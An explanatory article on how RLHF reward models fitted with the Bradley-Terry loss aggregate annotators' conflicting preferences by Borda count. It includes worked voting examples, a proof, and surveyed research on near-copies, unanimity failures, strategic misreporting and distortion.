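# How RLHF reward models aggregate preferences by Borda count

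## How RLHF pools judgments, and why that is a vote

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, today mostly large language models, on people's judgments of what the systems produce. Developers usually combine many people's judgments into a single numerical score for each response, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. People often disagree, so the procedure that produces the score also settles their disagreements. That makes it an aggregation rule, which is a procedure, such as a voting system, that turns many people's preferences into one ranking, one choice or one probability distribution. In an idealised version of RLHF, the rule is Borda count, a points system for elections that Jean-Charles de Borda introduced in the 18th century, though no developer chose it for this purpose.

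### From comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still being revised in September 2026, describes a basic pipeline with three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt with two candidate responses and says which is better, and they fit a reward model to these comparisons. The reward model gives each response to a prompt a single score. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number instead of text. Finally, the main model generates responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the main model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

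Annotators supply only comparisons, so developers need some assumption that links comparisons to scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It says that an annotator prefers response a to response b with probability

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them.

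Fitting the reward model means looking for the scores under which the annotators' actual choices were most probable. For each comparison, developers compute the log-loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and adjust the reward model to make the average over the whole dataset as small as possible. Suppose a leads b by 1. An annotator who picks a adds 0.31 to the total, and one who picks b adds 1.31. If 70 of 100 annotators pick a, the loss is smallest where σ equals 0.7, which is a lead of log(7/3), about 0.85.

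The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has one true strength and that every comparison is a noisy measurement of it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that this makes annotators interchangeable and treats a conflict between two of them as error around a common truth. Sometimes that is about right. If the question is which of two answers contains an arithmetic slip, the minority has probably misread something. But two reasonable people can also differ, and preference data reflect the annotators' instructions, culture and time pressure as well, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

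The 70–30 split could come from 100 people who hold the same view and each slip up 30% of the time, or from 70 people who would always pick a and 30 who would always pick b. The standard loss has no term for who made a comparison, so both populations lead to the same fitted gap of 0.85. That number estimates something the annotators share in the first case, but in the second it is the result of a vote expressed as log-odds and doesn't describe any individual annotator.

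Training the language model on the score can then magnify the majority's lead. The standard objective, which Halpern and colleagues set out, is to maximise average reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. At the exact optimum, each response's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(βr) and rescaled, where r is the response's reward and a larger β means a weaker penalty. With β at 10, a lead of 0.85 multiplies the odds of a against b by roughly 4,800. If the original model gave the two responses equally often, the new one would almost never give b, although 30 in 100 annotators preferred it.

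Lambert describes RLHF as "now just one piece of post-training", which is all the training that follows a model's initial training on web text. Much of the recent growth in post-training has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer or a piece of code is correct, without using anyone's preferences. Lambert reports that developers who do tune on preferences mostly use Bradley-Terry models. In *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course, he says that almost everyone reduces the annotators' rankings to chosen and rejected responses for the Bradley-Terry loss. One alternative is to prompt a language model to act as the judge, but such judges tend to score lower than conventional reward models on benchmarks built for reward models.

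Another alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward left implicit, so it has the same aggregation problem, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. The largest companies disclose less about their methods. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers. This is good evidence that human comparisons still go into frontier models, but it doesn't show what Anthropic fits to them.

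### Twenty-three voters and three rankings

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into a collective decision. One of its basic lessons is that the same ballots can support quite different outcomes. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, illustrate it with 23 voters who rank three alternatives:

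| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

The voters could be annotators, and the alternatives three responses to one prompt.

Borda count gives an alternative two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a third. C gets 25 points from 6 first places and 13 second places. B has 9 first places but only 6 second places, for 24 points. A gets 20, so the ranking is C, B, A.

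Instant runoff eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots to those voters' next choices. C has only 6 first places, so it goes out. Four of its ballots go to A and two to B, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The resulting ranking is A, B, C, the reverse of Borda's.

A third rule, ranked pairs, works from head-to-head majorities, and here something odd appears:

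| Contest | Votes |
|---|---|
| A against B | 12 to 11 |
| B against C | 13 to 10 |
| C against A | 15 to 8 |

Most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. This is a majority cycle, and it can occur even though every voter's ranking is consistent. Ranked pairs accepts the majorities from largest to smallest, discarding any that would complete a cycle. Here it discards the narrowest, A over B, which leaves the ranking B, C, A. Each of the three alternatives therefore comes first under a different well-known rule, although no voter has made a mistake or changed their mind. Choosing the method is itself a value judgment, as Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, concludes from cases like this.

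A Condorcet winner is an alternative that wins a majority against every other alternative head to head. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner, and this one has none because each of the three alternatives loses a contest. The Copeland rule ranks alternatives by how many head-to-head contests they win. Each alternative here wins one, so all three tie. The Copeland rule matters in practice because some developers take a majority vote among the annotators of each pair before fitting the reward model. This vote discards the margins, and Halpern and colleagues note that a Bradley-Terry model fit to the resulting majority labels follows the Copeland rule.

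The same table also gives the Borda count. C's 25 points are its 15 votes against A plus its 10 votes against B, since a ballot gives C one point for every response it places below C. Borda count can therefore be computed without full rankings, from the pairwise comparisons that RLHF annotators provide. Dividing a response's points by 46 (23 voters times two opponents) gives its Borda score, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The score is 0.54 for C, 0.52 for B and 0.43 for A.

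Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more alternatives, no rule can meet all of these requirements unless it makes one person a dictator: it turns every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks each pair only by how people rank that pair. In practice, designers of voting rules give up the last requirement and let the group's ranking of two alternatives depend partly on other alternatives. Borda count is one such rule. In the example, it ranks B above A, 24 points to 20, although a majority prefers A to B. Without C on the ballot, A would lead 12 to 11.

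A reward model has to give each response a single score, and no set of scores can exactly match the votes of the same 23 people. A's score would have to exceed B's by log(12/11), or 0.09, B's would have to exceed C's by 0.26, and C's would have to exceed A's by 0.63. For any three scores, the differences A − B, B − C and C − A add up to zero, but these add up to 0.98. Minimising the log-loss therefore gives the scores that best fit the three contests overall. When all three pairs come up equally often, those scores rank the responses C, B, A, which is also their Borda order.

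### What Conitzer and colleagues claim

The 23-voter example comes from a position paper that grew out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley and appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. Lambert is one of its twelve authors, who include computer scientists, philosophers and a mathematician. They make three claims relevant to reward models, some stronger than others.

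RLHF methods assume a true reward that everyone's preferences reflect, up to noise. If people's preferences differ beyond noise, Conitzer and colleagues write, fitting one reward model amounts to "a rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". The "or" matters because a hidden rule may still be a decent one. The complaint about opacity stands either way, since nobody can defend or contest a choice that nobody knows was made. The *Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* states that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral human preference, and that the score depends on how developers sampled the comparisons, which model of the labels they assumed and which loss they minimised.

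Conitzer and colleagues make the narrower claim that some standard approaches to RLHF implicitly use Borda count. They mention this in passing while discussing how badly Borda count handles near-identical alternatives. They don't prove it, but rely on Siththaranjan and colleagues, who connected Bradley-Terry fitting to Borda count in 2023. The claim doesn't extend to every approach, as the case of majority-vote labels shows.

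The third claim is a recommendation that developers make the aggregation of preferences an explicit step, "transparent and deliberate", and draw on social choice theory in designing it. Conitzer and colleagues do not say which rule to adopt or insist on one person, one vote, and they leave open whether more experienced annotators should count for more. They expect three benefits from a principled choice: a fairer system, more accurate feedback on questions of fact, and broader acceptance by the people affected. Existing research on voting as a way to settle factual questions gives some support to the second. For RLHF itself, Conitzer and colleagues argue for these benefits but do not measure them.

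How much the choice of rule matters depends on how much people disagree. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the single-score method has worked well on tasks where annotators largely agree, and if everyone ranked the responses identically, all the rules above would return that ranking. The problem arises only on prompts where people hold different values or want different things from an assistant. How often such prompts appear in real comparisons is an empirical matter, and Lambert still lists "Is disagreement noise or signal?" among the open questions in his 2026 lecture.

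The voting analogy is also open to a fair objection. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks all of them. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, written at the same time as the position paper, point out that little of this carries over to RLHF. The possible responses are unlimited, each annotator sees only a few of them, and each response reaches only a few annotators, who may not represent the people who will use the model. The purpose also differs, because a reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged rather than pick a winner. A judgment about one response therefore affects the scores of similar responses, which has no counterpart in counting ballots.

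This complicates the comparison with elections, but there is still a vote. Dai and Fleisig separate two problems that a reward model solves at once: generalising from the judgments to new responses, and deciding how to combine judgments that conflict. They found that RLHF researchers had worked almost exclusively on the first.

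## Why a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda score

It is easiest to see how a reward model combines conflicting judgments when it has nothing to generalise. Suppose there is one prompt with a fixed list of responses, and the developers know exactly what share of annotators prefers each response to each of the others. Suppose too that the reward model can give any response any score, whatever the others get. For this idealised case, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss gives rewards r for which

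r(a) > r(b) exactly when Borda(a) > Borda(b).

Their theorem concerns hidden context, their term for anything that affects a comparison but is not shown to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, the day of the week, a lapse of attention, or, in a mixed dataset, whether the annotator was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. The proof uses only the share of comparisons that each response wins, so it doesn't matter why people disagreed.

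### The proof

Write p(a, c) for the share of annotators who prefer a to c. The average log-loss on that pair is

−p(a, c) log σ(r(a) − r(c)) − (1 − p(a, c)) log σ(r(c) − r(a)).

Its derivative with respect to r(a) simplifies to

σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c),

which is the predicted chance that a beats c minus the actual share. If the model overrates a against c, lowering r(a) reduces the loss on that pair, and if it underrates a, raising r(a) does.

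But a has only one score, and that score has to serve against every opponent. The derivative of the total loss is therefore the sum of these gaps over all of a's opponents, and at the minimum the sum is zero:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c), summing over every c other than a.

Dividing both sides by the number of opponents makes the left side a's average predicted win rate and the right side a's Borda score, so the two are equal. The model can still mispredict a's win rate against particular opponents, as long as the errors cancel.

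It remains to compare two responses, a and b. Their opponents differ slightly, because a faces b but not itself. To remove the difference, let every response also face itself and count that as half a win. The equation still balances, since σ(0) is one half, and the order of the Borda scores doesn't change. Every response's predicted win rate now comes from the same function,

f(t) = the average of σ(t − r(c)) over all responses c,

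evaluated at the response's own score. This function rises with t, so a response with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate, and hence a higher Borda score. The converse follows in the same way.

The fit ranks responses in Borda order even if the Bradley-Terry model is not true of the annotators. If the model is true of them, the fit also recovers the real scores. The argument does depend on the logistic function, because with most other curves each gap in the derivative would carry a weight that depends on the predicted lead, and the average win rates would no longer have to match.

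The loss may have no minimum. If a response wins every comparison, its predicted win rate can approach 1 but never reach it, so the loss keeps falling as its score grows. To fix this, Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty on large scores, (λ/2) Σ r(a)², which adds λr(a) to the predicted side of the equation. That side still rises with r(a), so the penalty shrinks the scores without changing their order.

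Other points systems are ruled out because they need more information than pairwise comparisons provide. Suppose two annotators rank three responses B, A, C and C, A, B, and another two rank them A, B, C and C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly in both groups, so the comparison data are identical. Yet A has no first places in the first group and one in the second, so comparison data can't be used to determine which response would win a count of first places. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count is the only points system, apart from rescaled versions of it, that can be computed from the share of annotators who prefer each response in a pair. Some rules that don't award points by position, such as the Copeland rule, can also be computed from these shares.

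They checked this by fitting a model to simulated comparisons among alternatives numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's value was its number. Above 0.8, a hidden coin flip either doubled the value or reduced it to zero. The learned scores closely followed Borda count.

### A result from tournaments

Halpern and colleagues trace the theorem back to before RLHF. The equation that sets predicted wins equal to observed wins appears in a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. All of them assumed that the win probabilities came from a Bradley-Terry model. In 2009 Lowell Bruce Anderson and three colleagues related Zermelo's ranking to Borda voting, in a form close to the theorem above. Siththaranjan and colleagues later restated this result for RLHF.

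In the result's original setting, if every player meets every other equally often, ranking the players by fitted strength is the same as ranking them by number of wins.

### The fit to the 23 voters

The profile of 23 voters from Conitzer and colleagues shows how the errors cancel. When all three pairs come up equally often, the best-fitting rewards, shifted so that they add up to zero, are about 0.117 for C, 0.058 for B and −0.175 for A. They imply these predictions:

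| Contest | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| C over B | 51.5% | 43.5% (10 of 23) |
| B over A | 55.8% | 47.8% (11 of 23) |
| C over A | 57.2% | 65.2% (15 of 23) |

Each predicted win rate is off by 8 percentage points. C's is too high against B and too low against A, so the errors cancel and C's average matches its Borda score. The same holds for A and B.

The model predicts the wrong winner in two of the three contests. More data from the same population wouldn't help, because the fit already uses the exact shares and no set of scores can match a majority cycle.

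### Who the opponents are

A Borda score is an average over opponents, so it depends on how the opponents are chosen. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem more generally, with both responses in a pair drawn at random from some distribution. In RLHF that distribution is typically the output of a language model, so responses the model produces more often count for more as opponents.

This can change the outcome completely. Keep the 23 voters and their rankings as they are, and vary only how often the model produces each response. The scores below count a meeting between two copies of the same response as half a win:

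| Share of samples (A, B, C) | A | B | C | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one third each | 0.457 | 0.514 | 0.529 | C, B, A |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 0.473 | 0.511 | 0.505 | B, C, A |
| 5%, 90%, 5% | 0.512 | 0.502 | 0.449 | A, B, C |

When B makes up nine tenths of the samples, a response's rank depends almost entirely on how it does against B. A ranks first because it is the only response that a majority prefers to B. Any of the three responses can therefore rank first, depending on the sampling.

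If developers choose pairs less regularly, responses may face different mixes of opponents. Each response's predicted wins still equal its actual wins, but win rates are no longer comparable, since one response may have met mostly strong opponents and another mostly weak ones. The fit adjusts for opponents' strength, as chess ratings do. This adjustment is sound if responses really have a single strength, but if annotators simply disagree, the resulting ranking need not match the Borda order for any one set of opponents.

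### One label per pair, or a majority label

The theorem assumes that developers know what share of people prefers each response in a pair. In practice, usually only one annotator labels each pair, because a second label would double the cost (Xiao, Shi et al., 2025, *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*). With one label, the recorded share is either 0 or 1.

The theorem still applies to data of this kind, at least with the penalty on large scores. A response's Borda score in the data is now the fraction of its contests that it won, and ranking by contests won is the Copeland rule. So a response that beats every other in the data gets the highest reward. Borda count doesn't guarantee this in general, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that this result explains why RLHF works well anyway.

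The explanation is weaker than it looks, because it relies on a majority of the labels collected, which is just one person's opinion when each pair has one label. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a response to each of three rivals, which makes it the Condorcet winner in the population. If a different, randomly chosen annotator labels each of its three pairs, it wins all three only 22% of the time. Its average number of wins over repeated draws of annotators is 1.8, which is its Borda count among the whole population. Single labels therefore give a noisy version of the population's Borda count rather than its Copeland ranking. A reward model that learns from many similar prompts would average out some of the noise, which brings it closer to the Borda count.

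A prompt may have only one annotator, which leaves no votes to combine. In the OpenAI procedure that Xiao and colleagues cite, an annotator ranks four to nine responses to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. If one person ranks the responses consistently and nobody else sees the prompt, an unrestricted fit returns that person's ranking.

Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour under single labels "largely incidental". For developers who can afford several labels per pair, they propose fitting to majority-vote labels. The resulting ranking follows the Copeland rule for the annotators who voted, and approaches the population's Copeland ranking as the number of annotators grows. In the 60% example, 25 annotators per pair would raise the chance of three wins from 22% to about 61%. They acknowledge that the method needs far more annotators and data. The method also leaves the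 three responses in the 23-voter example tied.

### Reward models with shared parameters

A real reward model computes every score with the same parameters. Correcting one score therefore changes others, so the equation for each response no longer has to hold.

If everyone prefers a to b, Borda count gives a the higher score, because anyone who prefers b to some third response also prefers a to it. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a linear reward model can still rank b above a. Such a model computes the reward as a weighted sum of a response's numerical features. Using one corresponds to training only the last layer of a reward model. The result covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad family of other convex losses.

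The construction describes each response by two features and starts with three responses, a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). One group of annotators values both features equally and ranks the responses a, b, c. The other group dislikes the first feature, ignores the second, and ranks them c, b, a. If two thirds of the annotators belong to the first group, the Bradley-Terry fit gives the first feature a weight of about 0.47 and the second a weight of zero.

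We now add a near-copy of each response. The copy of c has slightly less of the first feature than c and a larger gain in the second. The first group prefers the copy because the gain outweighs the loss, and the second group prefers it because it has less of the first feature, which they dislike. If the copies are close enough to the originals, the fitted weights hardly change. The model still gives the first feature a positive weight and the second almost none, so it scores the copy below c even though every annotator prefers the copy.

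Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how the fit goes wrong when annotators disagree. A large gap between two scores then raises the loss, because it assigns a very low probability to the votes on the losing side. This in effect limits how large the weights can be. Within that limit, the weights depend most on comparisons between very different responses, or along directions that come up often, and very little on a unanimous preference between two near-copies.

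Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. Their polynomial example uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses for degree d, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. So for any fixed degree, unanimity fails on some dataset, though a large enough model may satisfy it on a given dataset.

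These are worst cases, and neither Ge and colleagues nor Hollender and Kraiczy measure how often real reward models overturn a unanimous preference. In both the linear and the polynomial constructions, the two responses in the reversed pair are nearly identical, so the scores are wrong by very little. Perfect agreement among many annotators is also rare, so Hollender and Kraiczy suggest thinking of the voters as a few principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In that case, a response can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get the higher reward. Both groups look for ways to restore unanimity.

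Shared parameters can also change the Borda order when voters aren't unanimous on any pair. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study the embedding, the list of numbers a reward model uses to represent each response before scoring it. Responses with the same embedding must get the same reward. If A and C had the same embedding in the 23-voter example, the best fit would give B a reward 0.09 higher than theirs, although C has the highest Borda score of the three.

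A more detailed embedding separates more responses, but it may also expose preference cycles that no set of scores can fit. Dong and colleagues show that the avoidable part of the loss is exactly the sum of two terms, one for information that the embedding discards and one for preferences that no single score can represent. In tests on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the first term fell and the second rose as the embedding became more detailed, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

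### From rewards to response probabilities

The language model is then trained on the rewards. Optimal training multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The multiplier rises with the reward, and Halpern and colleagues conclude that, in the idealised case, ranking responses by the ratio of new to old probability gives the Borda order.

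The Borda winner doesn't necessarily become the most common response after training. Suppose the original model gives A 80% of the time, B 15% and C, the Borda winner, 5%. With the fitted rewards and β at 10, training changes these to about 24%, 47% and 28%. C has the largest relative gain, nearly sixfold, but it started so low that B is now the most common response. A weak enough penalty for departing from the original model would give C nearly all the probability.

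Developers often sample the responses for comparison from that original model too. Its output probabilities then affect the outcome twice, because they determine which responses each one is compared against for its Borda score and are also the probabilities that the rewards multiply.

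## What Borda count does when annotators disagree

### Strength of feeling

A comparison records which response an annotator prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues show the harm this can do with the example of an AI assistant that helps high school students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from high-income families and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1, while it is worth 10 to the other 20%. Leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. Including it is better on average, since 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model scores the response without the information higher by log 4, about 1.39.

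That lead would be the same if the information were worth only 2 to the low-income students, but the average would then be −0.4, and leaving the information out would be better. Two populations can therefore produce identical comparisons even though different responses are best for them, and no rule that uses only the comparisons can choose correctly for both. Noisy choices help a little, because people choose less consistently when they care less. Even so, Halpern and colleagues explain that pooled win rates can't reliably identify the response with the highest average utility unless the probability of choosing a response rises linearly with its utility advantage, and the logistic curve is not linear.

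Borda count replaces each annotator's utilities with percentile ranks. A response's percentile rank for an annotator is the share of responses that the annotator values less, counting ties as half, and its Borda score is the average of these ranks over all annotators. If an annotator's utilities follow a normal distribution, responses one, two, and three standard deviations above the annotator's average are at the 84th, 98th, and 99.9th percentiles. The first standard deviation adds 34 percentile points and the third adds only about 2, so very strong preferences count for little more than fairly strong ones.

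Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and average utility still produce the same order if each response's deviations from its average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. They also assume a mild condition on how those deviations spread around zero. The chance that response a beats response b then depends only on the gap between their average utilities. The Pell Grant example violates the same-distribution condition, because opinions about including the grant information vary widely while everyone is neutral about leaving it out.

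A simulated test shows how Borda count can rank alternatives differently from average utility. Each alternative is a number a between 0 and 1, and its utility is a, except that above 0.8 a coin flip either doubles the utility or reduces it to zero. Average utility is therefore still a for every alternative. The Borda score, which is the chance of being preferred to a randomly chosen alternative, is a + 0.1 below the threshold and (a + 0.1)/2 above it, so it drops from 0.9 to 0.45 at the threshold. The alternative with the highest average utility, a = 1, gets the same score as a = 0.45. A system trained on the fitted rewards would favour alternatives just below 0.8.

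This isn't obviously a mistake. If the coin flip represents two halves of a population, an alternative just below 0.8 is worth almost 0.8 to everyone, while a = 1 is worth 2 to one half and nothing to the other. Halpern and colleagues say Borda count rewards broad acceptability, and mention the classic complaint that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

The usual argument for average utility is a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Both *The Sign Estimator* (2025) and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) use it to justify averaging utilities. The theorem assumes that individuals and society both obey the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, that society treats people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. It follows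 that society must rank prospects by the sum of individual utilities. The theorem concerns preferences over gambles, whereas annotators compare definite responses. It also doesn't explain how to put different people's utilities on a common scale.

By discounting strong preferences, Borda count also gives some protection against small groups that hold them. Each annotator contributes a percentile between 0 and 1, so 1% of annotators can change a response's Borda score by at most 0.01, however strongly they feel. If responses were scored by average utility, the same 1% could outweigh everyone else by caring a hundred times as much. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

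They also studied a conflict between two criteria in real data. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 3.7% of these prompts. A model trained on both halves did so for 25.1%.

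Distributional preference learning addresses this disagreement by predicting a range of scores for each response, which is wide where the annotators' criteria conflict. Ranking responses by the bottom 1% of this range instead of the average cut one version's failure rate from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. Under this ranking, a low score on any one criterion is almost enough to rule out a response, which suits safety better than matters of taste.

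### Majorities and near-copies

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B. With only these two, A wins. Now add B2, a slightly worse copy of B. The 60% rank the responses A, B, B2, and the 40% rank them B, B2, A. B now averages 1.4 Borda points per annotator and A averages 1.2, so B wins although most annotators rank A first. The Bradley-Terry fit gives A a 42% chance of beating B, although 60% of annotators prefer A.

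Borda count can rank B first even when average utility, like the majority, favours A. If the majority values A, B and B2 at 1, 0.1 and 0, and the minority values them at 0, 1 and 0.9, the averages are 0.6, 0.46 and 0.36. Average utility and all three head-to-head majorities then give the order A, B, B2, but Borda count still puts B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist, so Borda count has problems beyond siding with majorities against people who care more.

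B gains here because everyone notices that B2 is worse, so B wins that comparison easily. Copies that nobody can tell apart instead make one kind of response more common among the opponents. When B made up most of the samples, this was enough to reverse the order of the 23 voters' responses. Language models make this likely, as Halpern and colleagues point out, because their samples cluster around a few answers in many phrasings, and the number of phrasings has little to do with what people want.

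Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit is not robust to near-copies: adding one can noticeably change the scores of existing responses, however close the copy is. They propose giving each response x a weight w(x) and minimising

−Σ w(x) w(y) p(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²,

where the first sum runs over pairs of responses and p(x, y) is the share of annotators who prefer x to y. To find the weights, represent responses as points in a space and assign every location in that space to the nearest response. A response's weight is its share of the space. With responses at three corners of a square, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last one at (0.9, 1) leaves the first two with 0.34 and 0.24, while the original and its copy share the remaining 0.42. The copy therefore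 takes most of its weight from the response it resembles.

The guarantee assumes that annotators choose almost at random between responses that are close enough together. If everyone prefers B to its copy B2, B still ranks above A after weighting. With half the weight on A and a quarter each on B and B2, B's weighted win rate is 0.575 and A's is 0.55. A leads only when fewer than 90% of annotators prefer B to B2, compared with 80% in the unweighted fit.

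Developers also have to decide which responses count as close. The weights depend on the numerical representation of the responses, the distance measure and the boundaries of the space. If the representation places a sentence near its negation, the method would treat opposite answers as copies. Halpern and colleagues conclude that the method replaces finding duplicates with specifying when two responses are similar.

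Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator with different interests in food, art and romance. Under the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward on the original data, but art had the highest after they added near-copies. The weighted fit barely changed. They built this example to show the problem and caution that it doesn't show how common near-copies are in practice.

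Elections give some evidence of how often Borda count and majorities disagree. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) covers 421 elections, of which 228 had a candidate with an outright majority of first places. Two variants of Borda count failed to elect that candidate in 3 of the 228, and another variant failed once. All but two of the 421 elections had a Condorcet winner. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports that voting rules generally agree because a strong Condorcet winner often exists, and that Borda and Copeland regularly agree even without one.

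No one seems to have made a comparable count for annotators' preferences among language-model responses. The election figures may be too optimistic for this setting, because several responses can be paraphrases of one another, and candidates in an election are rarely that similar.

### Misreporting

Borda count can also reward annotators for lying. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, A, C. A wins with an average of 1.6 points to B's 1.4. If the 40% report B, C, A instead, A drops to 1.2 and B wins. They only have to lie when comparing A with C, by choosing C even though everyone considers it the worst response.

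To do this, they need a rough idea of how other people will vote and a reason to care about the result. An organised group rating a public chatbot might have both, but a contractor paid per comparison probably has neither.

Using more information about each annotator can make it easier for one of them to distort the result. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines a method that estimates each annotator's reward separately and maximises the sum. A single annotator can make this method's result almost arbitrarily bad by feigning a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including that annotator, cares about. Under Borda count, if k annotators label equally often, each can change a response's score by at most 1/k.

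A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof form of RLHF with k annotators achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible total utility. Their proof uses Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite's theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed alternatives. Random dictatorship, one of the strategyproof methods that Wojtowicz and colleagues study, adopts the preferences of a randomly chosen annotator. If no utilities are negative, it achieves at least 1/k of the best total on average, because each annotator has a 1/k chance of getting their favourite outcome.

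Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by settling for approximate strategyproofness under extra assumptions. They assume that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features. They estimate each annotator's weights separately, with a margin of error, and take the median for each feature. They then pick the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. Exaggeration affects a median less than a mean. If five annotators give a feature weights of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8, the mean is 4 and the median is 3. If the last annotator claims 80 instead, the mean rises to 18.4 and the median stays at 3.

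With k annotators, n comparisons from each, and d features, the amount an annotator could gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), provided that each annotator's comparisons cover the range of possible policies. The shortfall in average utility has two parts, of order √(d/k) and k√(d/n). Ignoring constants, if there were 100 annotators and 10 features, each annotator would need to make well over 100,000 comparisons before the second part became small. The method also assumes that the model can adjust each feature independently, for instance making its responses warmer without making them longer.

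The first part of the shortfall shrinks only if the median weight approaches the mean as more annotators join. That wouldn't happen with the college applicants, because the median student slightly dislikes the grant information no matter how many students the developers ask. In this case, using the median to resist exaggeration means ignoring the low-income students' real and much stronger preference.

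### How much average utility is lost

Even if comparisons can't identify the best response, a rule may guarantee one that is nearly as good. Researchers measure this with distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the rule delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 5 means the rule may deliver only a fifth of the best achievable average utility.

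Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated the distortion of RLHF. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). Here β measures how sharply people choose, and is unrelated to the β that set the strength of training in earlier sections. They proved that if each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

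(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. Borda count's distortion is at most the square of this number.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Floor for any rule | Upper bound for Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large β, Borda count's distortion is also at least about β, which is twice the floor. Its exact growth therefore lies somewhere between β and β². Maximal lotteries, which choose a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average, reach the floor exactly.

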